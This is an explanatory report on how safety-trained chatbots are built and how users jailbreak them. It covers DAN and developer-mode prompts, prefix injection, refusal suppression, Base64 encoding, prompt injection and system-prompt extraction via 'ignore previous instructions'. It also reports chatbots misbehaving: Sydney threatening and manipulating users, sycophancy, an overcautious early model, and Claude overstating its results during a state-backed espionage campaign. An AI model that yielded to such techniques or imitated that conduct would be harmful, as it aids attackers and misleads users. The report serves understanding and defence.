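# How polite, safety-tuned chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bing Chat are manipulated by their users

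## How chatbots are trained to be polite and safe, and what manipulating one means

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and Bing Chat, which Microsoft added to its search engine a few months later, are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Their makers train them further to answer politely and to decline requests that could cause harm. Since ChatGPT's release, users have shared prompts on social media that get around this training. How the training fails in these cases depends on what it consists of and what it rewards.

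### From a text predictor to an assistant

Every such chatbot starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. During training, the model takes a passage from a huge collection, much of it from the internet, and guesses the next token (a word or part of a word). It then compares its guess with the actual token and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. As Millière explains in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), this is enough to produce fluent text and a surprising range of skills, but nothing in the procedure favours truth over falsehood or rewards refusing a request. A base model treats a title that looks like the start of a dangerous manual as it would any other text to continue.

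Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of how a base model differs from a chatbot. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

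The first part of that further training is instruction tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to a range of requests, and assembled a set of about 13,000 prompts. It then continued training GPT-3, its base model, on these examples with the same next-token method, so that the model learned to predict what a helpful contractor would write.

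Preference training comes next. For many requests no single answer is the right one, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down what makes it so. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors therefore ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a second network, the reward model, to these rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score, and the difference between two scores corresponds to the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, write the relation as

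$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means that people would choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent.

Once the reward model is in place, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the judges are human, the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. ChatGPT went through the same three steps, according to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The InstructGPT team's contractors preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

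### What the preference objective rewards

In words, preference training looks for the model with the highest expected reward, minus λ times its divergence from the starting model. As a formula:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

Here x is a prompt from the training collection D, y is the model π's answer to it, and r(x,y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The first term is the average score over the training prompts, and it pushes the model towards answers that the judges would prefer. In the second term, π₀ is the model before this stage. The divergence is zero if the two models would give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that π₀ would rarely write. The number λ (often written β) sets how heavily the divergence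 is penalised.

Training penalizes a chatbot for moving away from its starting model because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a chatbot optimized hard enough against it will produce text that scores well without being good. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a chatbot against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that if the penalty weight, λ, is too low, the chatbot can exploit mistakes in the reward, while a weight that is too high ties it to the starting model's flaws.

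The penalty had little effect in Anthropic's early work. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point. By the preference formula, a tenth of a point moves an even choice to about 52.5 per cent. The researchers suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents as a theorem that the best possible model under this objective is a tilted copy of the starting model. The tilt multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to comply with a bad request or refuse it, and the refusal scores two points higher. With λ at 1, the tilted model refuses 88 per cent of the time; with λ at 0.5, it refuses 98 per cent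 of the time. No finite score raises this to 100 per cent. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it too makes unwanted answers rare without removing the model's ability to write them. The reward term is also an average over D, so kinds of prompt that are missing from D have no influence on it.

### Where refusals come from

The training described so far teaches a model to refuse requests only if the judges prefer refusals. OpenAI's contractors prioritized helpfulness during InstructGPT's training. As a result, the model usually followed the user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation.

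Bai and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests as well as to be helpful, using a separate set of comparisons for each goal. For helpfulness, paid workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into abuse or into helping with a crime, and picked the worse answer, which the model was then trained to avoid. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were "far easier to red-team", meaning that testers could get harmful answers from them more easily.

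The method made some early versions too quick to refuse, and they recommended therapy to users who had expressed any displeasure at all. A model can probably score very well on a harmful prompt just by recognising the harm and saying it can't answer, so refusing is easier to learn than helping. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also admitted a gap in their data. Because workers had picked out the worse answers, the models had seen many replies to avoid but, after the first exchange, almost no skilful replies to harmful requests.

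Anthropic then had an AI model make the judgements about harm, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Developers have since added a stage that rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. They still use preference training, which Lambert describes as largely about style.

The last layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a set of instructions that the operator (OpenAI, say, or a shop that rents the model for its help desk) places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can set the tone, name forbidden subjects and give the assistant a job. Operators like it because they can change it in minutes. Millière recounts that after press reports of unsettling conversations with Bing Chat in early 2023, Microsoft rewrote the chatbot's system prompt and its behaviour became much more acceptable. But the system prompt and the user's message reach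 the model as one sequence of tokens. Although markers show who wrote which part, the model uses both in the same way, as context for predicting the next word.

### Politeness, refusal and robustness

People who call a chatbot "safe" may mean that it is polite, that it usually refuses when someone openly asks for something harmful, or that its refusals hold up against someone trying to defeat them. This report calls the last property robustness.

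A model can be polite and still refuse almost nothing. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When they asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, presumably because it was better at following instructions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models retrained to be caring and friendly, with instructions to leave every fact unchanged, became less reliable and more likely to agree with the user.

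A polite chatbot can refuse a harmful request without being robust, meaning that it may still answer the same request when the prompt around it changes. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was asked what tools one would need to cut down a stop sign, and it declined, as OpenAI intended. It answered when the same question came with added instructions about the form of the reply, none of them harmful in itself. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since then, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in 2026.

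Refusal and robustness also need different tests. A fixed list of plainly worded requests is enough to test refusal. Robustness depends on the worst case, the one wording among millions that works, so a tester can assess it only by searching for that wording as an attacker would. The preference objective is an average over prompts that the developers chose, so it is much more relevant to the first test than to the second.

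### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues use "restricted behaviors" to mean whatever a given model's safety training teaches it to avoid. A jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a request for such behaviour, P, by sending a modified request, P′, instead. In the stop-sign case, P is the bare question and P′ is the question with its extra instructions.

The researchers sort the results into three categories. A result is "Good Bot" if the model refuses P′, "Bad Bot" if it gives an on-topic answer to P, and "Unclear" otherwise, such as when someone asks about a bomb and gets a recipe for a bath bomb. These categories record whether the model stopped refusing, not whether its answer was accurate or useful to a criminal, so a count of successful jailbreaks is not a count of harms. The researchers' impression was that the answers often looked informative, but they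 didn't grade them.

The definition also depends on the model. One company may train its chatbot to refuse a request that another company's chatbot answers as an ordinary question. Nobody can jailbreak a base model, because it hasn't been trained to refuse requests.

This attacker has only the chat window. He cannot inspect the model's parameters or training data, edit the system prompt or rewrite earlier messages, but he can try one wording, read the reply and try another. Any ordinary user has the same access, which explains why jailbreaks spread so quickly on social media. The definition describes a single modified request, but it can easily be extended to manipulation over several messages by letting P′ stand for everything the user types.

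### What a jailbreak is not

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or the user's. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, and the page's author has hidden a line in white type telling chatbots to praise a product. The summary then praises the product, and the user is the victim. The attacker did not have to overcome a refusal, because safety training does not forbid praising a product.

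Millière treats jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection, whereas the 2025 taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST, lists "direct and indirect prompt injection" and "misuse violations" separately, according to the OECD's summary. Separate terms seem better because the remedies differ. A developer can try to counter jailbreaks by teaching the model to recognise disguised harmful requests. That won't help when an injected request is harmless, and the model has to track whose instructions to follow.

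Extracting the system prompt means getting the chatbot to print its hidden instructions. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to reveal the discounts it may offer only to people who complain. The methods often resemble those used in jailbreaks, but the user is trying to obtain the operator's text, which may be embarrassing or commercially sensitive without being dangerous.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. It can occur even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia, be told it is Canberra, and object that it is surely Sydney. If the model then apologizes and changes its answer to Sydney, the user, who wanted the truth, has accidentally led the model to abandon it. Someone else could exploit the same weakness deliberately, and if they get an answer the model would otherwise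 have refused, that is a jailbreak.

Finally, a chatbot can simply be wrong. The InstructGPT team asked their model why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there were many theories and listed several before adding that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers suspected that the model had not learned to handle false premises because its training set contained few questions with them.

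## Reported cases, from ChatGPT and Bing Chat to 2026

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, users were publishing transcripts of it breaking OpenAI's rules, and journalists have covered such transcripts ever since. They often group together users who set out to get around a refusal and users who asked an ordinary question and got an abusive reply. These cases need different remedies, because making a chatbot harder to manipulate does little to prevent unprovoked abuse.

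### DAN and "developer mode"

In December 2022 Reddit users began to share a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI free of OpenAI's rules. When the prompt worked, ChatGPT swore, made confident predictions about the future and sometimes wrote violent text that it otherwise declined to write. A version from February 2023 added a game in which DAN started with a number of points, lost some for every refusal and "died" when they ran out.

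Another popular prompt asked ChatGPT to simulate a fictional "developer mode", supposedly built by OpenAI for testing, and to answer every question twice, once normally and once without restrictions. Both prompts put the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse.

When a wording stopped working, users announced that OpenAI had patched it and wrote another. They numbered the versions like software, and the count passed ten within months. OpenAI did update ChatGPT repeatedly, but users couldn't reliably tell whether a prompt had failed because of a patch or by chance. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next.

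Under Wei and colleagues' definition, DAN is a jailbreak whenever the user wants something ChatGPT would refuse. Much of what users posted was tamer. A stock-market forecast in DAN's voice, for example, is mostly made up, though OpenAI would rather ChatGPT didn't write it.

Prompts of this kind still get past some much newer models. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) records a test of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An automated scanner called garak sent it DAN-type prompts like those that circulate online, and the model passed on 100 of 256 replies, or 39 per cent. The scanner fails a reply when it finds none of the usual phrases of refusal, so the failed replies were not necessarily harmful.

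Reporting has become more orderly since OpenAI had to learn of new jailbreak versions from Reddit. Cullen (2025) described two jailbreaks in a numbered vulnerability note for the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for software flaws, and credited the people who had found them. Both worked on chatbots from several companies. DeepSeek was notified on 6 March 2025, weeks before the note's update of 25 April, although the note lists it as "not affected" by the first jailbreak. Various affected companies told CERT that they had changed their services to stop the jailbreak.

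### Bing Chat's hidden instructions

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got it to print its system prompt by telling it to ignore its previous instructions. The prompt included the chatbot's development code name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, repeated the result on 9 February.

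A chatbot can invent a system prompt as easily as any other text, so one printout would have proved little. But two people had obtained matching instructions, and on 14 February Microsoft confirmed to *The Verge*, a technology site, that they were genuine. Liu had extracted a system prompt by overriding the operator's instructions with his own, so he had also carried out a prompt injection. He hadn't obtained anything dangerous, since the rule he broke existed to keep a code name out of the press.

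The hostile replies that followed are harder to blame on users. Von Hagen had manipulated Bing Chat the week before, but this time he only asked what it thought of him. It searched the web and found his posts about its instructions, which became part of the text from which it predicted its answer. It replied that he was a threat to its integrity and that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

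Other users had done even less to provoke Bing Chat. According to Fortune (2023), it insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to "change their attitude" when they tried to correct it. This is close to the opposite of sycophancy, because the model rudely rejected a valid correction.

Microsoft also had an earlier warning. A complaint posted on its support forum in November 2022, under the name Deepa Gupta, described an earlier version of Sydney that Microsoft was testing in India. Fortune (2023) uncovered the exchange on 24 February. When the user proposed reporting the chatbot, it answered that nobody would listen. When the user offered to share screenshots, it called this "a futile and desperate attempt". The only evidence is what the user posted. If it is authentic, Sydney's hostility predates both the public preview and the students' attacks, and it arose while the user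 was trying to complain.

### How far Kevin Roose led the conversation

The most famous of these conversations was between Bing Chat and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, on the evening of 14 February 2023. It lasted two hours, and the newspaper published the whole transcript. In his column, which also ran in *The Irish Times* as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), Roose wrote that the chatbot declared "out of nowhere" that it loved him, then tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

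Roose's questions certainly helped prompt the dark fantasies that made headlines. He asked the chatbot about its name and its rules, and then, as The Blaze recounts, about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. The chatbot described the fantasies in response to these questions. Roose admitted in the column that he had pushed it out of its comfort zone to test what it was allowed to say. To that extent he was doing what a jailbreaker does, using a hypothetical subject to approach a forbidden one.

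Shortly before the chatbot declared its love, Roose had called himself its friend and asked it to share a secret that it had never told anyone. By then the model was continuing a long, intimate exchange between a lonely machine and a sympathetic listener, and a declaration of love is a fairly predictable next line in a story like that. Roose hadn't asked for one, but his messages had helped lead to it.

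His questions don't explain the rest of the evening. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023) quotes his account of the next hour, in which he told Sydney he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but it kept returning to its love for him. When he mentioned a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, it replied that the dinner had been boring. Any steering he did during this hour was away from the subject of love, so the hour was not a jailbreak.

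He seems to have pushed the model into an unusual kind of conversation, where it then stayed against his wishes. One transcript can't show how hard he had to push, and Microsoft published no reruns of the conversation with blander questions. The complaints from Gupta and from the testers who were right about the year suggest that Bing Chat could become hostile without any talk of shadow selves, but they don't show that it would also have declared love.

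Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that this was "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having". According to Fortune, he added that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. That claim is hard to accept in full given the Gupta complaint, since a tester had apparently found something similar three months earlier and posted it on Microsoft's forum.

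### Microsoft's limits on length

Microsoft's explanation was that long chats confuse the model. A few days after the Roose conversation, it announced in *The new Bing & Edge* a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new session. A new session removes the earlier exchanges from the text that the model continues, so the limit works whether or not the user led the conversation astray.

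Microsoft justified the 5-turn limit with its own data, saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 5 turns is only 10 messages, and Microsoft didn't say how many conversations had between 10 and 50 messages, which the limit would also cut short. Many users complained that Bing Chat had become useless. Microsoft also changed the system prompt so that the chatbot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and decline to discuss its own existence.

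Microsoft soon loosened the caps, raising the daily limit to 60 turns within days and to 100 on 24 February, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports. In March, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*, it raised the limits from 6 to 10 turns per session and to 120 per day. They later reached 30 per session and 300 per day. The session limit was then six times the original cap, so Microsoft evidently came to rely on other measures as well.

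Users also brought Sydney back on purpose. In 2023 Cristiano Giardina built a web page containing invisible instructions. When a user opened the page beside Bing Chat, the instructions displaced the system prompt and restored the Sydney persona. In February 2024 users circulated prompts that made the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that these were deliberate attempts to bypass its filters and not something people would experience in normal use. That defence was reasonable for the 2024 prompts, but it would not have explained what testers saw a year earlier.

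### Safeguards that weaken without an attacker

In August 2025, two and a half years after Microsoft blamed long chats, OpenAI described a similar problem in ChatGPT. It wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period may give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

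The change in this example comes from the accumulated conversation. The user isn't trying to get around a refusal and may be in no state to plan anything. OpenAI's statement shows that the company had seen such failures, but OpenAI did not say how common they were or how long a conversation had to be before they began.

The parties to a case can also disagree about whether the same events were manipulation or drift. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI on the day it published the statement. They allege that, over months of conversation, ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information it should have withheld. In its court response that November, OpenAI argued that he had misused the product and circumvented its safety measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

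Calling a disguised request a jailbreak doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. A developer that knows its safeguards weaken over long conversations can't reasonably treat every failure in those conversations as an attack.

### Company chatbots

Shops and delivery firms began adding chatbots built on other companies' language models to their websites in 2023, and customers soon tested them. That December, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tried the ChatGPT-based sales assistant on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to describe each answer as legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and the assistant accepted.

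Bakke's screenshots spread widely, and other visitors got the assistant to write computer code and recommend rival car brands. The dealer took the assistant down, and Bakke never got the car. The dealer was the victim of a prompt injection, because Bakke had replaced its instructions to the assistant with his own.

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the parcel company DPD's chatbot about a missing delivery. It couldn't help him or give him a phone number for anyone who could. To amuse himself, he asked it for a poem about a useless chatbot, got it to swear by telling it to disregard its rules, and had it call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world.

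Beauchamp got the chatbot to swear by telling it to ignore the rules, which counts as a small manipulation. He got the poem simply by asking, and nothing DPD had put in place stopped the chatbot from writing it. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service. Both companies had rented a general-purpose model that would write almost anything harmless on request and had tried to limit it to customer service.

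Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot an honest question about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his flight. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The false answer he relied on therefore cost the company more than the one-dollar offer, which was obtained by a trick and which nobody could have taken seriously.

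Some operators have looked for these problems before opening a chatbot to the public. The British government's digital service wrote that internal testers had jailbroken GOV.UK Chat, its experimental assistant for questions about public services, and that no language model is immune to jailbreaking (GDS, 2024).

### Spies who posed as security testers

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

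The operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. They built a system that gave it small technical tasks one at a time, such as examining a network or testing a password. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. Each request looked innocent on its own, and the claimed job explained it, since real security firms give their employees such tasks.

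This was a full jailbreak, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with break-ins and the disguise got around that refusal. DAN prompts ask the model to change character and enter a rule-free mode, whereas these operators gave it a false account of the facts, under which helping would have been the right thing to do. A model that sees only text can do little to check such an account.

By Anthropic's estimate, Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

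Anthropic is the only source for this account. Some outside security researchers complained that it had published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let others confirm the account or check their own networks for the same attackers. The report also recommended that defenders use AI, and Anthropic sells Claude for that purpose. However, the company was admitting that outsiders had deceived its own product into attacking real organisations, which it seems unlikely to have invented.

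### Mindgard's reports of 2026

Several of the most widely reported jailbreaks of 2026 came from Mindgard, a British company founded by Peter Garraghan, a computing professor at Lancaster University. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits from news of weak safeguards. It had given its findings to the BBC, whose reports were the source of much of the coverage.

The first of these findings was a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised images of invented and real people. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that the company found it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, but Mindgard later told the BBC that another method still worked.

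Many people had been sharing a prompt that made ChatGPT draw something funny. In May, Mindgard reported to OpenAI that a slightly altered version made GPT-5.4 produce gory and sexualised pictures, although the wording named no subject. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which summarises the BBC's June report, Mindgard first got an automated reply, and it easily bypassed an attempt to block the prompt. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers then told the BBC that further small changes defeated those too.

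This case fits the definition of a jailbreak awkwardly. Mindgard acted as an attacker would, changing the prompt and using it repeatedly to obtain forbidden pictures. But the user never describes the pictures he wants, so the model has no plain request to recognise and refuse. Someone who came across the altered wording by accident would get the same pictures without trying to manipulate the model.

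OpenAI says it protects images in several layers. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, it describes checks on the text of a request before the model draws anything, and separate classifiers that examine images. The text checks can find very little in an innocent-looking prompt, so catching misuse depends mostly on the image classifiers.

In July Mindgard reported that the same technique worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. This time journalists tried it themselves, and Grok repeatedly refused, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and supplied a video of a recent success. Both accounts could be true if the prompt works only some of the time, but nobody can tell how often it works without knowing the number of attempts. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios.

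Mindgard also found in July that it could get two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Garraghan said that a jailbroken Kimi would "freely offer up recommendations about other topics that are also nefarious". Mindgard believed that an attacker could also use a compromised K2.6 to run programs on Moonshot's computers and reach the internet from there, but it didn't claim to have done this.

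Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later and published its findings on 12 September. According to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on the BBC, Mindgard said that Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. Moonshot then began an internal review. It told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, and told Mindgard that in its own tests, its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests.

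Moonshot and Mindgard may both be right, since a model that refuses most harmful requests can still be easy to manipulate. Neither Moonshot's refusal rate nor Mindgard's demonstration shows whether the advice was accurate enough to help anyone build a weapon, and bdnews24 does not mention a biologist checking it.

Moonshot also has fewer ways to repair the fault than OpenAI does. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone with enough computing power can download its parameters and run it. Moonshot can patch its own service, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

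## Conflicting goals and inputs that safety training never covered

Wei and colleagues argued that the jailbreaks users kept finding in 2023 resulted from the way companies train chatbots. They proposed two explanations. The first, competing objectives, is that a prompt can make a model's training to refuse conflict with the rest of its training. The second, mismatched generalization, is that a model understands many kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse. Researchers still sort attacks this way, for example in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

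### When a refusal conflicts with the rest of the training

Pretraining, the initial next-token stage, rewards a model for continuing a text naturally, while later stages reward it for doing what the user asks and for refusing harmful requests. Most prompts don't bring these goals into conflict. Giving a soup recipe to someone who asks for one, for example, satisfies all of them. An attack based on competing objectives is a prompt that makes refusing a poor way to meet the other goals.

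The simplest attack of this kind is prefix injection, in which the user asks a harmful question and tells the model to begin its answer with a particular eager phrase. Wei and colleagues suggest that this works in two steps. First, the model writes the phrase because the instruction to do so is harmless, and training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. Then it has to continue an answer that already sounds like agreement, and in its training texts an eager opening rarely leads to a refusal.

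The formula for the ideal tuned model gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. With λ at 1, a two-point lead for refusing multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^{2}$, which is how an even split became 88 per cent refusals. Suppose instead that after the eager opening, the starting model is 50 times as likely to comply as to refuse. The odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{comply})} = \frac{1}{50} \times e^{2} \approx 0.15$$

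which means that the tuned model refuses only about 13 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model can give way even though the reward for refusing is as large as before.

In refusal suppression, the user forbids apologies, disclaimers and the stock phrases chatbots use to decline. Each rule is an ordinary request about style, but following them makes the usual opening words of a refusal unlikely. Once the model has begun to answer, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. Even a ban on long words can suppress refusals, because the model learned to refuse in a professional tone that relies on them.

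DAN fits this explanation well. The prompt contains many detailed instructions about how to play the character, and a refusal would break most of them. The prompt also has the model begin its answers with DAN's name, as in a script. After that label, the most natural continuation is what a character who can "do anything" would say, so instruction-following and pretraining both work against a refusal.

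### Requests in forms that safety training missed

Mismatched generalization happens when safety training leaves many of a model's abilities uncovered, and it doesn't require conflicting goals. Developers pretrain a model on hugely varied text, then tune it for safety on a much smaller and more uniform set of prompts. If a harmful request relies on an ability that the safety tuning didn't cover, the model may understand the request and answer it like any other.

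Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A sentence in Base64 looks like gibberish to a person, but GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, an early version of Anthropic's chatbot, could read it, probably because the internet text they were trained on contained a lot of it. Probably no one had thought to include harmful requests in Base64 in the models' safety training.

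Many other disguises rely on the same gap. Users can replace letters with similar-looking numbers, write in Morse code, use a milder synonym for a sensitive word, split the word into pieces or translate the whole request. They can also leave the request in plain English and make something else about the prompt unusual. For example, users have asked for the answer in a data format meant for computers, or put the harmful request in the middle of several unrelated ones.

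A disguise of this kind doesn't necessarily hide the request from the model. In one published transcript, GPT-4 decoded a question about money laundering into plain English and then refused to answer it. The plain wording may have contributed to the refusal, but one transcript isn't enough to establish that.

### Thirty methods on three models

To test their explanations, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo (a smaller OpenAI model) and Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. The methods included simple attacks based on each explanation, combinations of those attacks, and four role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The 30 also included the unaltered request, as a control, and several deliberately weakened versions of other attacks.

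The researchers began with 32 harmful requests. They took half from the evaluation examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and adapted the other half from Anthropic's tests, so the companies had had ample opportunity to train against them. The researchers also had GPT-4 write a larger set and kept the 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 declined when asked plainly. They didn't look at this held-out set until they had finished collecting data, so they couldn't have tailored their attacks to it.

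They set the models to pick the most likely token at every step, which removed most of the randomness. Then they labelled more than 5,500 replies by hand as a refusal, an on-topic harmful answer or unclear. The table gives the percentage of the 32 requests that got an on-topic harmful answer.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Eager opening | 28 | 22 | 0 |
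| Neutral opening | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Rules against the wording of refusals | 28 | 25 | 16 |
| The same rules inverted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded request and encoded answer | 3 | 34 | 38 |
| Encoded request with no other text | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | 3 | 94 | 81 |
| At least one method | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The weakened versions are the best evidence for the explanations, because they show which part of an attack matters. When the researchers replaced the eager opening with "Hello!", the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 per cent (from seven requests to two). That could be partly luck, but the number on GPT-3.5 also fell, from nine to one. The researchers got a clearer result when they inverted the rules against the wording of refusals, so that the prompt invited apologies and disclaimers. No model then gave a harmful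 answer to any request.

GPT-4 answered 5 of the 32 requests when they were encoded in Base64 and sent with no other text. This is probably the most telling result for mismatched generalization, because the prompt contains no instruction that a refusal would break. GPT-4 answered more of the requests, 34 per cent, when it was also told to encode its answer. Encoding only the request, with an instruction to answer it, worked on 9 per cent, and encoding only the answer worked on 6 per cent. The full attack may therefore exploit both weaknesses, since a model that writes in Base64 can't begin with the familiar words of a refusal.

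Most simple methods failed on most requests, but combining them was far more effective. The strongest combination on GPT-4 used an eager opening, rules against refusing, encoding, restrictions on style and the format of a website article. It succeeded on 94 per cent of the original requests and 93 per cent of the held-out ones. Combinations are also hard to prepare for, because even ten simple methods can be combined in 1,013 ways.

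Every model gave a harmful answer to each of the 32 requests under at least one method. On the held-out set, the researchers tried only the three best methods, and at least one of them worked on 96 per cent of requests with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Claude v1.3. They called this an adaptive attack, but they only checked whether any method on a fixed list worked. An attacker who also learned from the replies would have done at least as well.

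### Refusing the form of a request, or not understanding it

Claude v1.3 was much better than the OpenAI models at resisting role-play. AIM worked on 75 per cent of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Wei and colleagues write that all the role-play attacks failed on Claude, although in their own results one version of "developer mode" worked on 9 per cent of the requests.

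This resistance seems to have come from learning to refuse certain kinds of role-play, whatever the user asked for, rather than from a better grasp of what was harmful. When the researchers put a harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", into each attack, Claude failed to answer it under two of the four role-play prompts. Other kinds of attack still worked on Claude. Disguising the sensitive words succeeded on 59 per cent of the requests, and burying the request among unrelated ones succeeded on 47 per cent.

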